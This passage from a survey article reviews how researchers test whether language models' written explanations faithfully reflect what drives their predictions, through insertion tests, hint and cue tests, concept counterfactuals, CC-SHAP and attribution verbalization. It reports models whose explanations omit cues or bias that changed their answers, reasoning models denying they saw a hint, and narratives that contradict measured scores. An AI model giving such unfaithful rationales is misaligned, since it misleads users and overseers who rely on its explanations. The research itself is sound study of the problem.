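| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 | 20.9 | 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4 | 16.9 | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.3 | 21.0 | 94% |

The averages and shares are new calculations, and they are close to those from Mayne and colleagues' swap test, despite the different task and much weaker models. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the help comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information about the particular model. In this study, the task information probably included facts from the missing passage, which any of the three models could have supplied.

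### Training models to write more predictive explanations

If the accuracy of predictions on changed inputs is a good measure of an explanation, it could also serve as a training signal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for chains of thought from which a simulator could predict its answers to related questions. They selected questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer, so the simulator could not predict the model's answer by giving its own. Training raised the simulator's accuracy on such questions by only about 2 points.

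Karvonen and colleagues trained models on written explanations of the behavior they had investigated. On new cases, the resulting explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations often contained confident, specific, but wrong claims about the effect of an edit.

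## Experiments that change the input and check the rationale against the effect

Prediction tests need a simulator to work out what an explanation implies about a changed input. In a more direct experiment, which needs no simulator, the experimenter changes the input, checks whether the classifier's prediction changes, and, if it does, checks whether the rationale mentions what changed it.

Suppose a classifier labels the body-shaming tweet "offensive". The experimenter inserts "political" before "liar", and the label changes to "non-offensive". Only that word changed, so it must have affected the prediction. The experimenter then asks for a rationale for the new label. The rationale "The tweet complains about someone taking money" fails the test because it leaves out the inserted word, while "Calling her a political liar is political criticism" passes. If the insertion does not change the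 label, the simplest version of the test is inconclusive.

A failure is more informative than a pass because it shows that the rationale left out something that affected the prediction. A rationale that passes mentions the word but may still make a false claim about it.

### Inserting words

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) ran this test on T5 models that predicted and explained labels for e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE. In ComVE, the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense. The researchers trained another T5 model to suggest insertions and tried four of its suggestions at each of four positions in a text. They did the same with random adjectives and adverbs.

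In one e-SNLI example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit and the second reads "A tall person in a suit." When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the prediction changed from neutral to contradiction, which makes sense because the suit is black. But the model's rationale was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the color.

The table shows the system with the most failures on each dataset:

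| Dataset | Texts where an insertion changed the label | Share of these with an explanation that left out the insertion | Share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67.31% | 55.03% | 37.04% |
| CoS-E | 67.45% | 87.54% | 59.04% |
| ComVE | 61.80% | 83.98% | 51.90% |

These figures do not estimate how many explanations are unfaithful. The researchers tried up to 32 insertions per text and counted a text after a single failure, so a longer search would have produced higher figures. An insertion may also make a model rely on different words elsewhere in the text, and an explanation that names those words could be correct. Atanasova and colleagues think this is rare but did not test whether it is.

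Their second test turns the explanation into a new input. One model labeled a pair of sentences neutral and explained that "people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". The researchers then gave it the pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", and it predicted that the second followed from the first. According to the paper's results table, the test found such contradictions for 8% to 10% of e-SNLI texts and 23% to 40% of ComVE texts, depending on the system.

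Researchers still use the insertion test. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), for example, a GPT model writes 20 insertions for each text.

### Counting mentions that should not be there

A model can get a perfect score on the insertion test by repeating the whole input as its explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that an explanation should mention influential words more often than words that had no effect. They also object to counting only changes in the predicted label, because a shift in a label's probability from 49% to 51% can change the prediction, while a much larger shift from 1% to 49% may not.

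They measure the effect of an insertion by the total variation distance between the model's predicted probabilities before ($P$) and after ($Q$):

$$\text{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}|P(y) - Q(y)|$$

In one e-SNLI item, the task is to judge whether four horses pulling a carriage are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" lowered Llama 2 70B's probability for neutral from 75.0% to 4.9% and raised its probability for contradiction from 23.6% to 94.4%, a distance of 0.70 between the two predictions. The model's new explanation mentioned the inserted word: "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny."

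The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Repeating the whole input no longer helps, because mentions then have no connection with effects. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it explained its answer after giving it:

| Dataset | Label-changing insertions left out | Correlation between effect and mention |
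|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA looks best by the original measure but worst by the new one. Its explanations are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most insertions whether or not those insertions affected the prediction.

The correlation has a problem of its own, which Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, found when they tested 75 models. Most random insertions have little effect. On ComVE, only 1.4% of them changed the label predicted by Qwen 2.5 72B. Let $h$ be the share of label-changing insertions that the explanations mention, $f$ the share of other insertions they mention, and $k$ the number of label-changing insertions divided by the number of others. If both effects and mentions count simply as yes or no, the correlation is

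$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(h - f)}{\sqrt{(hk + f)\,\big((1-h)k + (1-f)\big)}}$$

Suppose 1.4% of insertions change the label. Short explanations mention 40% of these insertions and 5% of the rest, while long explanations mention 90% and 40%. Long explanations distinguish the two groups better, with a gap of 50 points compared with 35, but the correlation between mentioning an insertion and the label changing is 0.12 for long explanations and 0.18 for short ones. When so few insertions change the label, it is mostly unnecessary mentions that lower the correlation.

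Siegel and colleagues' alternative, F-AUROC, does not depend on how rare the label changes are. They ask a model for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot $h$ against $f$ for each length. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about effects and 1 if mentions match effects perfectly.

Larger models scored higher within each family, and more accurate models tended to score higher on every measure. Siegel and colleagues caution that in common-sense tasks, an accurate model probably uses reasons that people would accept, so a plausible explanation is often a true one. The same models may do worse when their real reason is one that people would disapprove of.

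### Cues that explanations leave out

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tests chain-of-thought explanations by adding cues that could change the model's answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes the design. The prompt suggests an answer, or contains worked examples whose correct answer is always A. In another version, edits to the question encourage the model to rely on a stereotype. A chain of thought fails if the cue changes the model's answer but the reasoning does not acknowledge it with a statement such as "Because you suggested A."

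Parcalabescu and Frank ran a version of this test on 100 e-SNLI items per model. Chat versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon passed 18% to 47% of the time, and the base versions only 1% to 6%. GPT-2, a much weaker model, passed every time because the cue did not affect it, so a high score can mean that a model ignored the cue rather than that its rationales acknowledged the cue's influence.

According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), later work found that reasoning models sometimes deny seeing a hint that changed their answer. Such a denial is false, but leaving the hint out is harder to interpret. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model may not recognize the cue as an influence, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An explanation that omits the hint may be right about other causes,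 but it is of little use to a developer trying to detect the hint's influence.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) applied the idea to language models that judge other models' output. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries and explained their verdicts. In most of the experiments, a single model had written both summaries, and their content was the same. The researchers changed only the labels, which attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older summarization program. They also tried swapped labels, uninformative badges and no labels.

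The judges gave a first verdict under swapped labels, and when the researchers then revealed the correct labels, they changed it 76% to 85% of the time. The researchers never asked them to judge again without new labels, so some of these changes may come from being asked a second time. The rate fell to between 5% and 22% when the judges had to write notes with quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone. But under this procedure they also rated 82% to 94% of the pairs equal when they saw no labels, so there were fewer preferences to reverse.

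The explanations changed even when the verdict did not. Tapwal and colleagues report an average difference of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. By their formula, the vectors representing the two explanations would then point in largely opposite directions, which is hard to believe for two comments on the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, which the paper also defines. A clearer result is that when the verdict stayed the same, Mistral's wording matched the displayed label in about 43% of cases and Llama's in 25% to 35%, compared with about 10% or less for the other three models.

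An explanation can be faithful without being stable under irrelevant labels, although the researchers treat this stability as a necessary condition for reliable explanations. If a judge preferred a summary because of its label and gave the label as the reason, its explanation would be faithful but would fail the stability test.

### Changing concepts instead of words

Random adjectives produce odd sentences, and explanations usually refer to ideas, not single words. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes whole concepts. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and picked the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but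 never gender.

Matton and colleagues compare two numbers for each concept $C$ in a question $x$. The causal effect (CE) is how much the model's answers change when the concept takes other values. Let $P(Y \mid x)$ be the probabilities of the model's answers, $x_{c \to c'}$ the question after the concept changes from $c$ to $c'$, and $\mathcal{C}'$ the set of alternative values. The causal effect is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference that ALMANACS used for its simulator's errors:

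$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

The explanation-implied effect (EE) is how often the model's explanations, for the original question and the changed versions, indicate that the concept influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in the question:

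$$F(x) = \text{corr}\big(\text{CE}(x, \cdot),\ \text{EE}(x, \cdot)\big)$$

A model scores well if it often cites the concepts that change its answers and rarely cites the others.

To estimate these quantities, GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and their possible values, then rewrites the question with one concept replaced or removed. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version and have GPT-4o identify the concepts that each explanation presents as influential. Fifty answers give a noisy estimate, so a statistical model pools information across questions. It assumes that concepts of the same category, such as gender and wealth, have effects of similar size within a dataset, though the direction may differ between questions.

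The researchers tested three models on 30 questions from Turpin and colleagues' version of the BBQ social bias benchmark and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table gives average faithfulness with 90% credible intervals:

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

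Matton and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 explained its answers to the bias questions more faithfully than the two more advanced models, but the intervals overlap too much to establish that ranking. Still, their results show no sign of the improvement with model capability that Siegel and colleagues found on common-sense tasks.

The results for single concepts are more informative than the averages. In one example, a rich man checks an oven and a low-income man asks for help with measurements at a bake sale. The question is who is incompetent, and "Undetermined" is one of the options.

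| Concept | GPT-3.5 CE | GPT-3.5 EE | GPT-4o CE | GPT-4o EE | Claude CE | Claude EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited the men's tasks, which hardly affected its answers, and never cited their wealth, which affected them most. All three models almost always answered "undetermined". When the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help. The GPT models had said they answered "undetermined" because the question was ambiguous, but removing that information made it no clearer. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models avoid judging people whose social group is mentioned, and that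 the explanations hide this.

Social bias was also missing from the explanations. Swapping the two men's wealth made GPT-3.5 more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich. This runs against the usual stereotype, and the explanations never mentioned wealth as a reason. Across the dataset, hidden bias was more common for GPT-3.5, while hidden safety behavior was more pronounced for GPT-4o.

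GPT-3.5 left out wealth but still received a faithfulness score of 0.72 on this question, because it correctly cited the concept with the largest effect. Claude received 0.45, although all three concepts had the same tiny effect on its answers. Identical effects can't correlate with anything, so Claude's score must come mainly from pooling across questions.

One of the medical questions concerns a 19-year-old who collapses at cheerleading practice, refuses food and calls herself fat. Her mental status on arrival affected Claude's choice of long-term treatment more than any other concept (an effect of 0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, whose effects were 0.07 and 0.10. A doctor who used the explanations to check Claude's recommendation would therefore have looked at evidence that had little effect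 on it.

Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes makes mistakes when it edits questions and that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. If a patient's symptoms already imply a test result, removing the result from the text may not change the model's answer, even if the model used that result.

### Explanations that a model can check itself

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, ask for explanations in a form that can be checked by running the same model again. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the three forms as a list of the important words, a copy of the text with those words removed, and a copy edited so that the model's own prediction should change. Madsen and colleagues found that the results depended on the model and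 the task. For sentiment classification, edited texts were most faithful for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and removal for Falcon 40B. But a model can do better on the first two checks by listing or removing more words than necessary, since nothing limits the number.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, studied the edited texts with ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. Each model labeled a film review or an e-SNLI pair, edited the text to reverse its own label, and then labeled the edited text. These are the shares of edits that succeeded with the basic prompt:

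| Model | Film reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama 70B | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 93.7% |

On average, doubling a model's size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence for the label.

Another prompt had the model name the important words first and then change only those. The edits matched the human evidence better, but according to the paper's discussion, they reversed the label less often. This is true compared with a prompt that kept the original answer in the conversation, which succeeded 65.4% of the time on average. But the success rate was slightly higher than the basic prompt's (62.9% against 61.7%, by a new calculation from the full results). The abstract's statement that naming the words first did not consistently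 improve faithfulness is more accurate.

A model's success at editing a review to reverse its own prediction is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Changing "dull" to "engaging" will reverse almost any competent model's prediction, so a model can succeed by using general patterns in positive reviews. Small models may fail simply because they edit or classify badly.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

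Parcalabescu and Frank object that none of these experiments measures faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with one another, so they can show only whether the outputs are consistent. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the answer and the explanation could agree on every test even if entirely different parts of the network produced them.

Their alternative, CC-SHAP, looks at how the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each input token contributes to an output by hiding many different combinations of tokens. If $\phi_j$ is the contribution of token $j$, its share is

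$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

For an explanation, CC-SHAP averages these shares over all the tokens the model writes. The score is the cosine similarity between the list of shares for the answer, $C(P)$, and the list for the explanation, $C(E)$:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{C(P)\cdot C(E)}{\|C(P)\|\,\|C(E)\|}$$

Suppose "fat", "ugly" and "liar" contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the label "offensive". If they contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the explanation, the score is 0.98. If they instead contribute 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to the explanation, the score is 0.32.

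Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and eight versions of earlier tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The earlier tests disagreed widely. On e-SNLI, the base version of Llama 2 7B passed 65% of the word-insertion trials and 1% of the cue trials. CC-SHAP scores were low throughout; on e-SNLI, they ranged from −0.11 to 0.18 for explanations written after the answer. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral usually scored higher than the base versions, while Falcon showed no clear pattern. Of the earlier tests, word insertion agreed with CC-SHAP most often. There was no trend with model size.

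Parcalabescu and Frank claim only that CC-SHAP comes closer to the model's internal workings, not that it measures faithfulness. It also fails to account for the explanation's meaning. "The word 'ugly' decided the label" and "The word 'ugly' made no difference" contradict each other, but both could score well because both depend heavily on "ugly".

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel and colleagues reply that changing an input reveals something about how a model reasons. If the prediction changes, the model depends on the altered part of the input in that context, and one can check whether the explanation reflects this. They add that tests that look inside a model are not necessarily better. One method for finding a model's knowledge in its activations later turned out to pick up unrelated features in many cases.

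Deleting "ugly" from an input can show that a classifier depends on the word, but not which internal steps connect the word to the label. Knowing which words matter may be enough for a developer who wants to find out why a classifier removes harmless posts. But a rationale that describes a sequence of reasoning steps also makes a claim about the internal steps, which this experiment can't verify.

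### Running the test on a separate classifier

Researchers built these tests mostly for models that explain their own predictions. In some of Atanasova and colleagues' systems, one network wrote the explanation and a second network received it as input before choosing the label. Dolly, by contrast, wrote its explanations after the classifier had chosen the label.

The basic procedure still works for an external rationale. The experimenter runs the classifier on the original tweet and on an edited one, and records the change in its probabilities. The explainer then receives the edited tweet and the classifier's new label, and the experimenter checks whether its rationale mentions the edit. The score is the correlation between effects and mentions across many edits. Matton and colleagues' method can also be applied, with the causal effects measured on the classifier and the implied effects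 taken from the explainer's rationales.

The objection about self-consistency mostly doesn't apply here, because the experiment compares one model's claims with another model's measured behavior. CC-SHAP is much less useful here, because the classifier and the explainer could rely on the same words, and so get a high score, even if the explainer described the classifier incorrectly.

The explainer is not told which word the experimenter inserted or what the label was before, but it can still score above zero by naming words that would matter to most people. One could control for this by scoring the same rationales against a second classifier that gives the same labels. If they score equally well, they contain general knowledge about offensive language and nothing specific to the first classifier.

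A good test needs both edits that remove the stated reason and edits that express it in other words. Suppose the rationale for flagging "she is ugly" is "The text insults a woman's appearance". Classifier A flags any text containing the word "ugly", and classifier B flags insults. Deleting the insult changes the label for both, so the rationale seems right for both. Replacing "ugly" with "hideous" keeps the insult, but only B still flags the text, which shows that the rationale is wrong about A.

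Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) tested external rationales on changed inputs in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*. Their classifier, built on the image model CLIP, predicted whether a sentence followed from a picture, contradicted it or did neither. A modified GPT-2 received the picture, the sentence and the predicted label, and wrote the explanation. Another language model then rewrote the sentence according to the explanation's logic. If the classifier predicts that "The dog is barking at the girl" follows from a picture, and the explanation is "The dog is an animal", it should also predict that "The animal is barking at the girl" follows. If it predicts that "The dog is on the sofa" contradicts the picture, and the explanation is that a dog is not a cat, it should predict that "The cat is on the sofa" follows.

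The score is 1 minus the divergence between the expected and the actual prediction, so 1 is the maximum. GPT-2's explanations averaged 0.126. When the researchers gave GPT-2 only the label, without the picture or the sentence, the average fell to −0.245. Leakage-adjusted simulatability did not detect this decline and instead rose slightly, from 0.047 to 0.068.

The averages do not show what share of the explanations was faithful. The classifier may reject a rewritten sentence because it misreads the picture, and the rewriting sometimes goes wrong. The method also relies on explanations that relate one thing to another, such as "A dog is not a cat". A rationale about "multiple instances of insults related to body shaming" does not have this form, so testing it would require a different way to turn the stated reason into edited tweets.

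## Rationales compared with, and built from, measurements of the classifier

Editing a tweet tests one change at a time, whereas attribution methods score every word of the text. Researchers can compare all these scores with a rationale, or give them to the explainer before it writes one.

### How SHAP and Integrated Gradients score words

SHAP estimates Shapley values, the scores behind CC-SHAP. It treats the words as if they joined the text one after another. Each word changes the classifier's output by some amount when it joins, and the word's score is the average of that change over every possible order. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ words and $v(S)$ the output when only the words in $S$ are present. The score of word $j$ is

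$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Suppose a classifier gives a tweet a 90% chance of being offensive if it contains "fat", "ugly" or both, and 10% otherwise. In a tweet with both words, whichever is added first raises the chance by 80 points and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each word a score of 40. Those scores are exact, but deleting just one of the words would not change the output.

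Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients of the output $F$ between the neutral baseline $x'$ and the text's actual representation $x$:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

Both methods need a stand-in for an absent word, such as a blank or an average, and the choice changes the scores. SHAP also has too many feature orders to try them all, about $5 \times 10^{19}$ for 21 features. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) used four orders, which still took about 440 runs of the model per prediction. They warn that other settings could change the scores. Researchers often check attributions by deleting the highest-scoring features, but the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that this check has severe limitations. So when a rationale and an attribution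 disagree, either may be wrong.

### Ten sentences from a mathematics lesson

Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, studied automatic ratings of teaching. Expert observers had watched elementary school mathematics lessons and rated the teacher's feedback in each 15-minute segment from 1 to 7. The researchers trained eight BERT-type models to predict the rating from a transcript and used SHAP to score each sentence's influence. They also prompted nine larger language models to predict the rating and, separately, to list the ten most influential sentences. The researchers call these lists rationales, but the lists contain only sentence numbers.

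The researchers then deleted the top ten sentences one by one and had the same model rate the transcript again after each deletion. For six of the models, they also deleted random sentences of similar length.

| Model | Who chose the sentences | Average fall in rating per deletion | Same, random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.0329 | 0.0082 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.0219 | 0.0075 |
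| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.0049 | −0.0064 |
| Qwen3 235B | the model itself | 0.0388 | −0.0036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | the model itself | 0.0174 | −0.0076 |
| Mistral Small | the model itself | 0.0033 | 0.0016 |

The effects are small. Even for Qwen, losing all ten sentences lowered the rating by less than 0.4 points.

A new calculation gives an average fall, across all the models Bueno and colleagues tested, of 0.018 with SHAP and 0.017 with the language models' own lists. This table therefore does not support their conclusion that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the lists. Rises and falls also cancel out in this measure, so a list that mixed helpful and harmful sentences would seem to have little influence.

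A second test provides better evidence because it evaluated both kinds of list on the same model. When the researchers deleted the sentences listed by the language models and had the BERT-type models rate the remaining text, the ratings changed much less than when they deleted the SHAP sentences. On average, the two kinds of list shared only one or two sentences out of ten. Like Dolly, the language models had been given the text but no information about the smaller model that rated it.

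However, the lists had some overlap in effect, since deleting a BERT-type model's top SHAP sentence often sharply shifted a language model's rating as well.

The trained models had also learned little that could be explained. The best one was off by 0.96 points on average, the same as always guessing the median rating, and its predictions clustered around 4.14 with a standard deviation of only 0.16. SHAP can describe such a model, but the comparison might turn out differently for a model that could tell good feedback from bad.

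### What a model says about a feature in general

AlMarri and colleagues asked more broadly whether a language model can correctly report which way a feature pushes its predictions. Four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters estimated from financial records how likely it was that a company would go bankrupt, a borrower would repay a loan, or a finance worker's license would lapse. In separate prompts, the researchers named one numerical feature at a time and asked the models whether its impact would be positive, neutral or negative.

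The researchers compared the model's answers with SHAP scores. For 250 records per task, they calculated the correlation between a feature's value and its SHAP score, counting anything above 0.1 as a positive impact and anything below −0.1 as a negative one. The table shows how often the model's answer agreed.

| Model | Answer only | Answer with a brief explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
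| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Guessing would give about 33%. The researchers conclude that the models cannot identify a feature's impact, which is too strong for Gemma but fair for Qwen. Each model answered questions about only 47 features in total, so the smaller differences may well be due to chance.

The wording of the question matters more, because it asked about the feature's impact on "the classification task" and didn't mention the model's own predictions. A model could correctly answer that high profits make bankruptcy less likely and still misuse the profit figures when making predictions. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the answers came from words such as "cash" and "profit" in the feature names, and suggest replacing the names with codes.

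So the study is weak evidence about introspection, but it is relevant to external rationales. An outside explainer must rely mainly on general knowledge, and in this study general knowledge about a feature was often a poor guide to how a particular model used it.

### Words that models pick out themselves

The next comparison seems to favor self-explanations. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) had four open models classify film reviews, news articles that might describe forced labor, and claims about the climate, then pick out the words that supported each answer. People had also marked such words.

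Agreement between models and people depended on the task. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English film reviews, but only 0.12 to 0.24 for climate claims. The film reviews average about 20 words and usually contain an obvious opinion word such as "dull" or "brilliant". The climate claims are often vague, and the people who marked them did not agree closely with one another either.

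For the reviews and the news articles, the researchers also masked words and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative. Early on, masking the words the models chose caused a drop at least as steep as masking the words people chose, and steeper than masking the words selected by two gradient-based attribution methods.

But the researchers had first sorted the models' words by their measured effect, with the most damaging first. In random order, the same words had a smaller effect. The attribution methods' words were ordered only by the methods' own rankings, so the winning approach combined a self-explanation with a measurement. The comparison with people is fairer, because the researchers sorted people's words in the same way.

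The attribution methods gave high scores to items that nobody would offer as a reason, such as the marker for the start of the text, dates, and the names "Reuters" and "CNN". Brandl and Eberle see this as a focus on structure instead of evidence. But if a model did rely on a news agency's name to detect forced labor, a developer would want to know, and a self-explanation would be unlikely to mention it. The study provides little evidence about such faults because the models explained only their correct answers.

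A linear classifier adds up a weighted score for each word, so each word's contribution can be calculated exactly rather than estimated. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, trained such classifiers and compared their most important words with explanations that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for its own labels. When R1 labelled a news topic correctly, its explanation mentioned, on average, 53% of the five words that most supported the linear classifier's label. For film reviews, the figure was 28%.

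R1 had no access to the linear classifiers, so these numbers are a rough estimate of how often an explainer without that access happens to name the important words. The estimate is rough because Patil did not check how many unimportant words the explanations mentioned.

When R1 was wrong about a news topic, it mentioned more of the words that counted against the linear classifier's label (25%, up from 15%). Patil takes this as a sign that explanations follow the evidence in the text. A simpler explanation is that when the two models disagree about a text, the words that count against the linear classifier's label are largely the words that favor R1's, so any explanation that defends R1's label will mention them.

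### Giving the explainer the scores

Adding attribution scores $S$ to a prompt like Dolly's changes the independence argument, because the rationale now comes from $p(z \mid x, \hat{y}, S)$, and $S$ depends on the classifier's internals. If two classifiers flag "she is ugly" for different reasons, the prompts may now differ.

Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, tried this with BERT classifiers of film reviews and news. They calculated Integrated Gradients scores and had GPT-3.5 put them into words. The most accurate format they found places a rounded score in brackets after each word. For a shortened version of the body-shaming tweet, with invented scores, such a prompt could read:

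> A classifier labeled this tweet "offensive". The number after each word estimates how far the word pushed the prediction towards that label or, if negative, away from it. The classifier saw only the words, not the numbers. Explain which words mattered most.
>
> she (0.02) is (0.01) a (0.00) fat (0.61) ugly (0.54) liar (0.37) who (0.01) takes (0.03) money (0.04) from (0.00) Iran (-0.08)

An accurate answer would be "The classifier relied mainly on 'fat' and 'ugly', and somewhat less on 'liar'." The answer "The tweet contains insults about her body" leaves out "liar". The scores do not support the answer "It accuses her of taking Iranian money", since "Iran" counted slightly against the label.

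The researchers measure omissions with coverage, the share of the total attribution that belongs to the words a rationale mentions. If $v_i$ are the scores of those words and $s_j$ the scores of all the words,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i |v_i|}{\sum_j |s_j|}$$

A rationale that names "fat" and "ugly" covers 67% of the attribution in the example, and adding "liar" brings it to 89%. A rationale doesn't need to reach 100%, which would mean listing every word with a nonzero score.

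The scores still cover only the words in this tweet, so when the explainer writes "insults about her body" instead of listing those words, that description is again a guess.

GPT-3.5 also made plainer mistakes. For one business story, it called "group" and "growth" important, though they had some of the lowest scores. In a film review, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". In 27.5% of the film reviews, it mistook negative scores, which count against the label, for negative sentiment. It made no such mistakes with news topics, where "negative" has no second meaning.

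Ten people with a background in computational linguistics still preferred GPT-3.5's explanations. For film reviews, they rated these explanations 5.80 out of 7 for helpfulness, compared with 4.73 for highlighted words and 4.46 for template sentences that a program filled in with high-scoring words. The template sentences always report the scores correctly. GPT-3.5's explanations helped people guess the classifier's label for film reviews but not for news.

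Without being asked to, GPT-3.5 flagged 55% of the classifier's wrong labels for film reviews and 23% for news, and it flagged almost no correct labels. Such warnings are more useful to a developer than a defense of the mistake. They may not be based on the scores, however, since a reader can often spot a wrong label from the text alone.

### Causes that narratives leave out or invent

Newer models still make errors of this kind. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), language models turned SHAP scores for tabular predictions into short narratives. The two most expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, were the most accurate. The most frequent error was a plausible statement that contradicted the scores. GPT-4o-mini, for example, named the status of a loan applicant's checking account as the most important feature regardless of its rank.

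Some errors came from having to justify the prediction. In a third of the cases about students' performance, the three most influential features all pointed towards passing, but two Mistral models described them as risks to fit the adverse prediction. So an explainer can simply justify the label, as Dolly did, even when its prompt includes a measurement.

These errors are at least easy to find. *How good is my story?* (2024) has a second language model extract the rank and direction that a narrative gives each feature, and a program compares them with the SHAP table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) also sends the mismatches back for correction. Nobody can check a rationale by Dolly this way, because it isn't based on a table. The check only shows that the narrative matches the table, so *How good is my story?* has to assume that the table is faithful in order to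 draw conclusions about the classifier.

Some systems put a simpler model between the classifier and the text. *MAINLE* (Serafim, Férrer Filho and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of language model agents to approximate any classifier with a small decision tree, which is meant to hold only for inputs close to the one being explained. It then describes the tree in ordinary sentences. Non-experts found these explanations easier to understand than those of a single explainer.

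That result concerns clarity, but a description could match the tree perfectly and still be wrong about the classifier if the tree is a poor copy of it. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* raises this problem for LIME, which also fits a simple model around one input, and recommends checking how closely the simple model matches the original. Here, that would mean running the tree and the classifier on many slightly edited versions of the tweet and counting how often they agree.

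### Training on measured explanations

Instead of supplying scores with every request, researchers can train a model to give explanations that match them. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* does this with Tulu 2, a family of open models based on Llama 2. The researchers replaced each word of a text in turn with a redaction marker and recorded how much the probability of the model's own label fell:

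$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

The researchers treated the word with the largest fall as the correct explanation. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, that word might be "hate". They used the word to build explanations in the three forms that Madsen and colleagues had tested: the word itself, the text with the word redacted, and an edited text such as "I love waking up early." They trained a separate model on 50,000 examples for each form and task.

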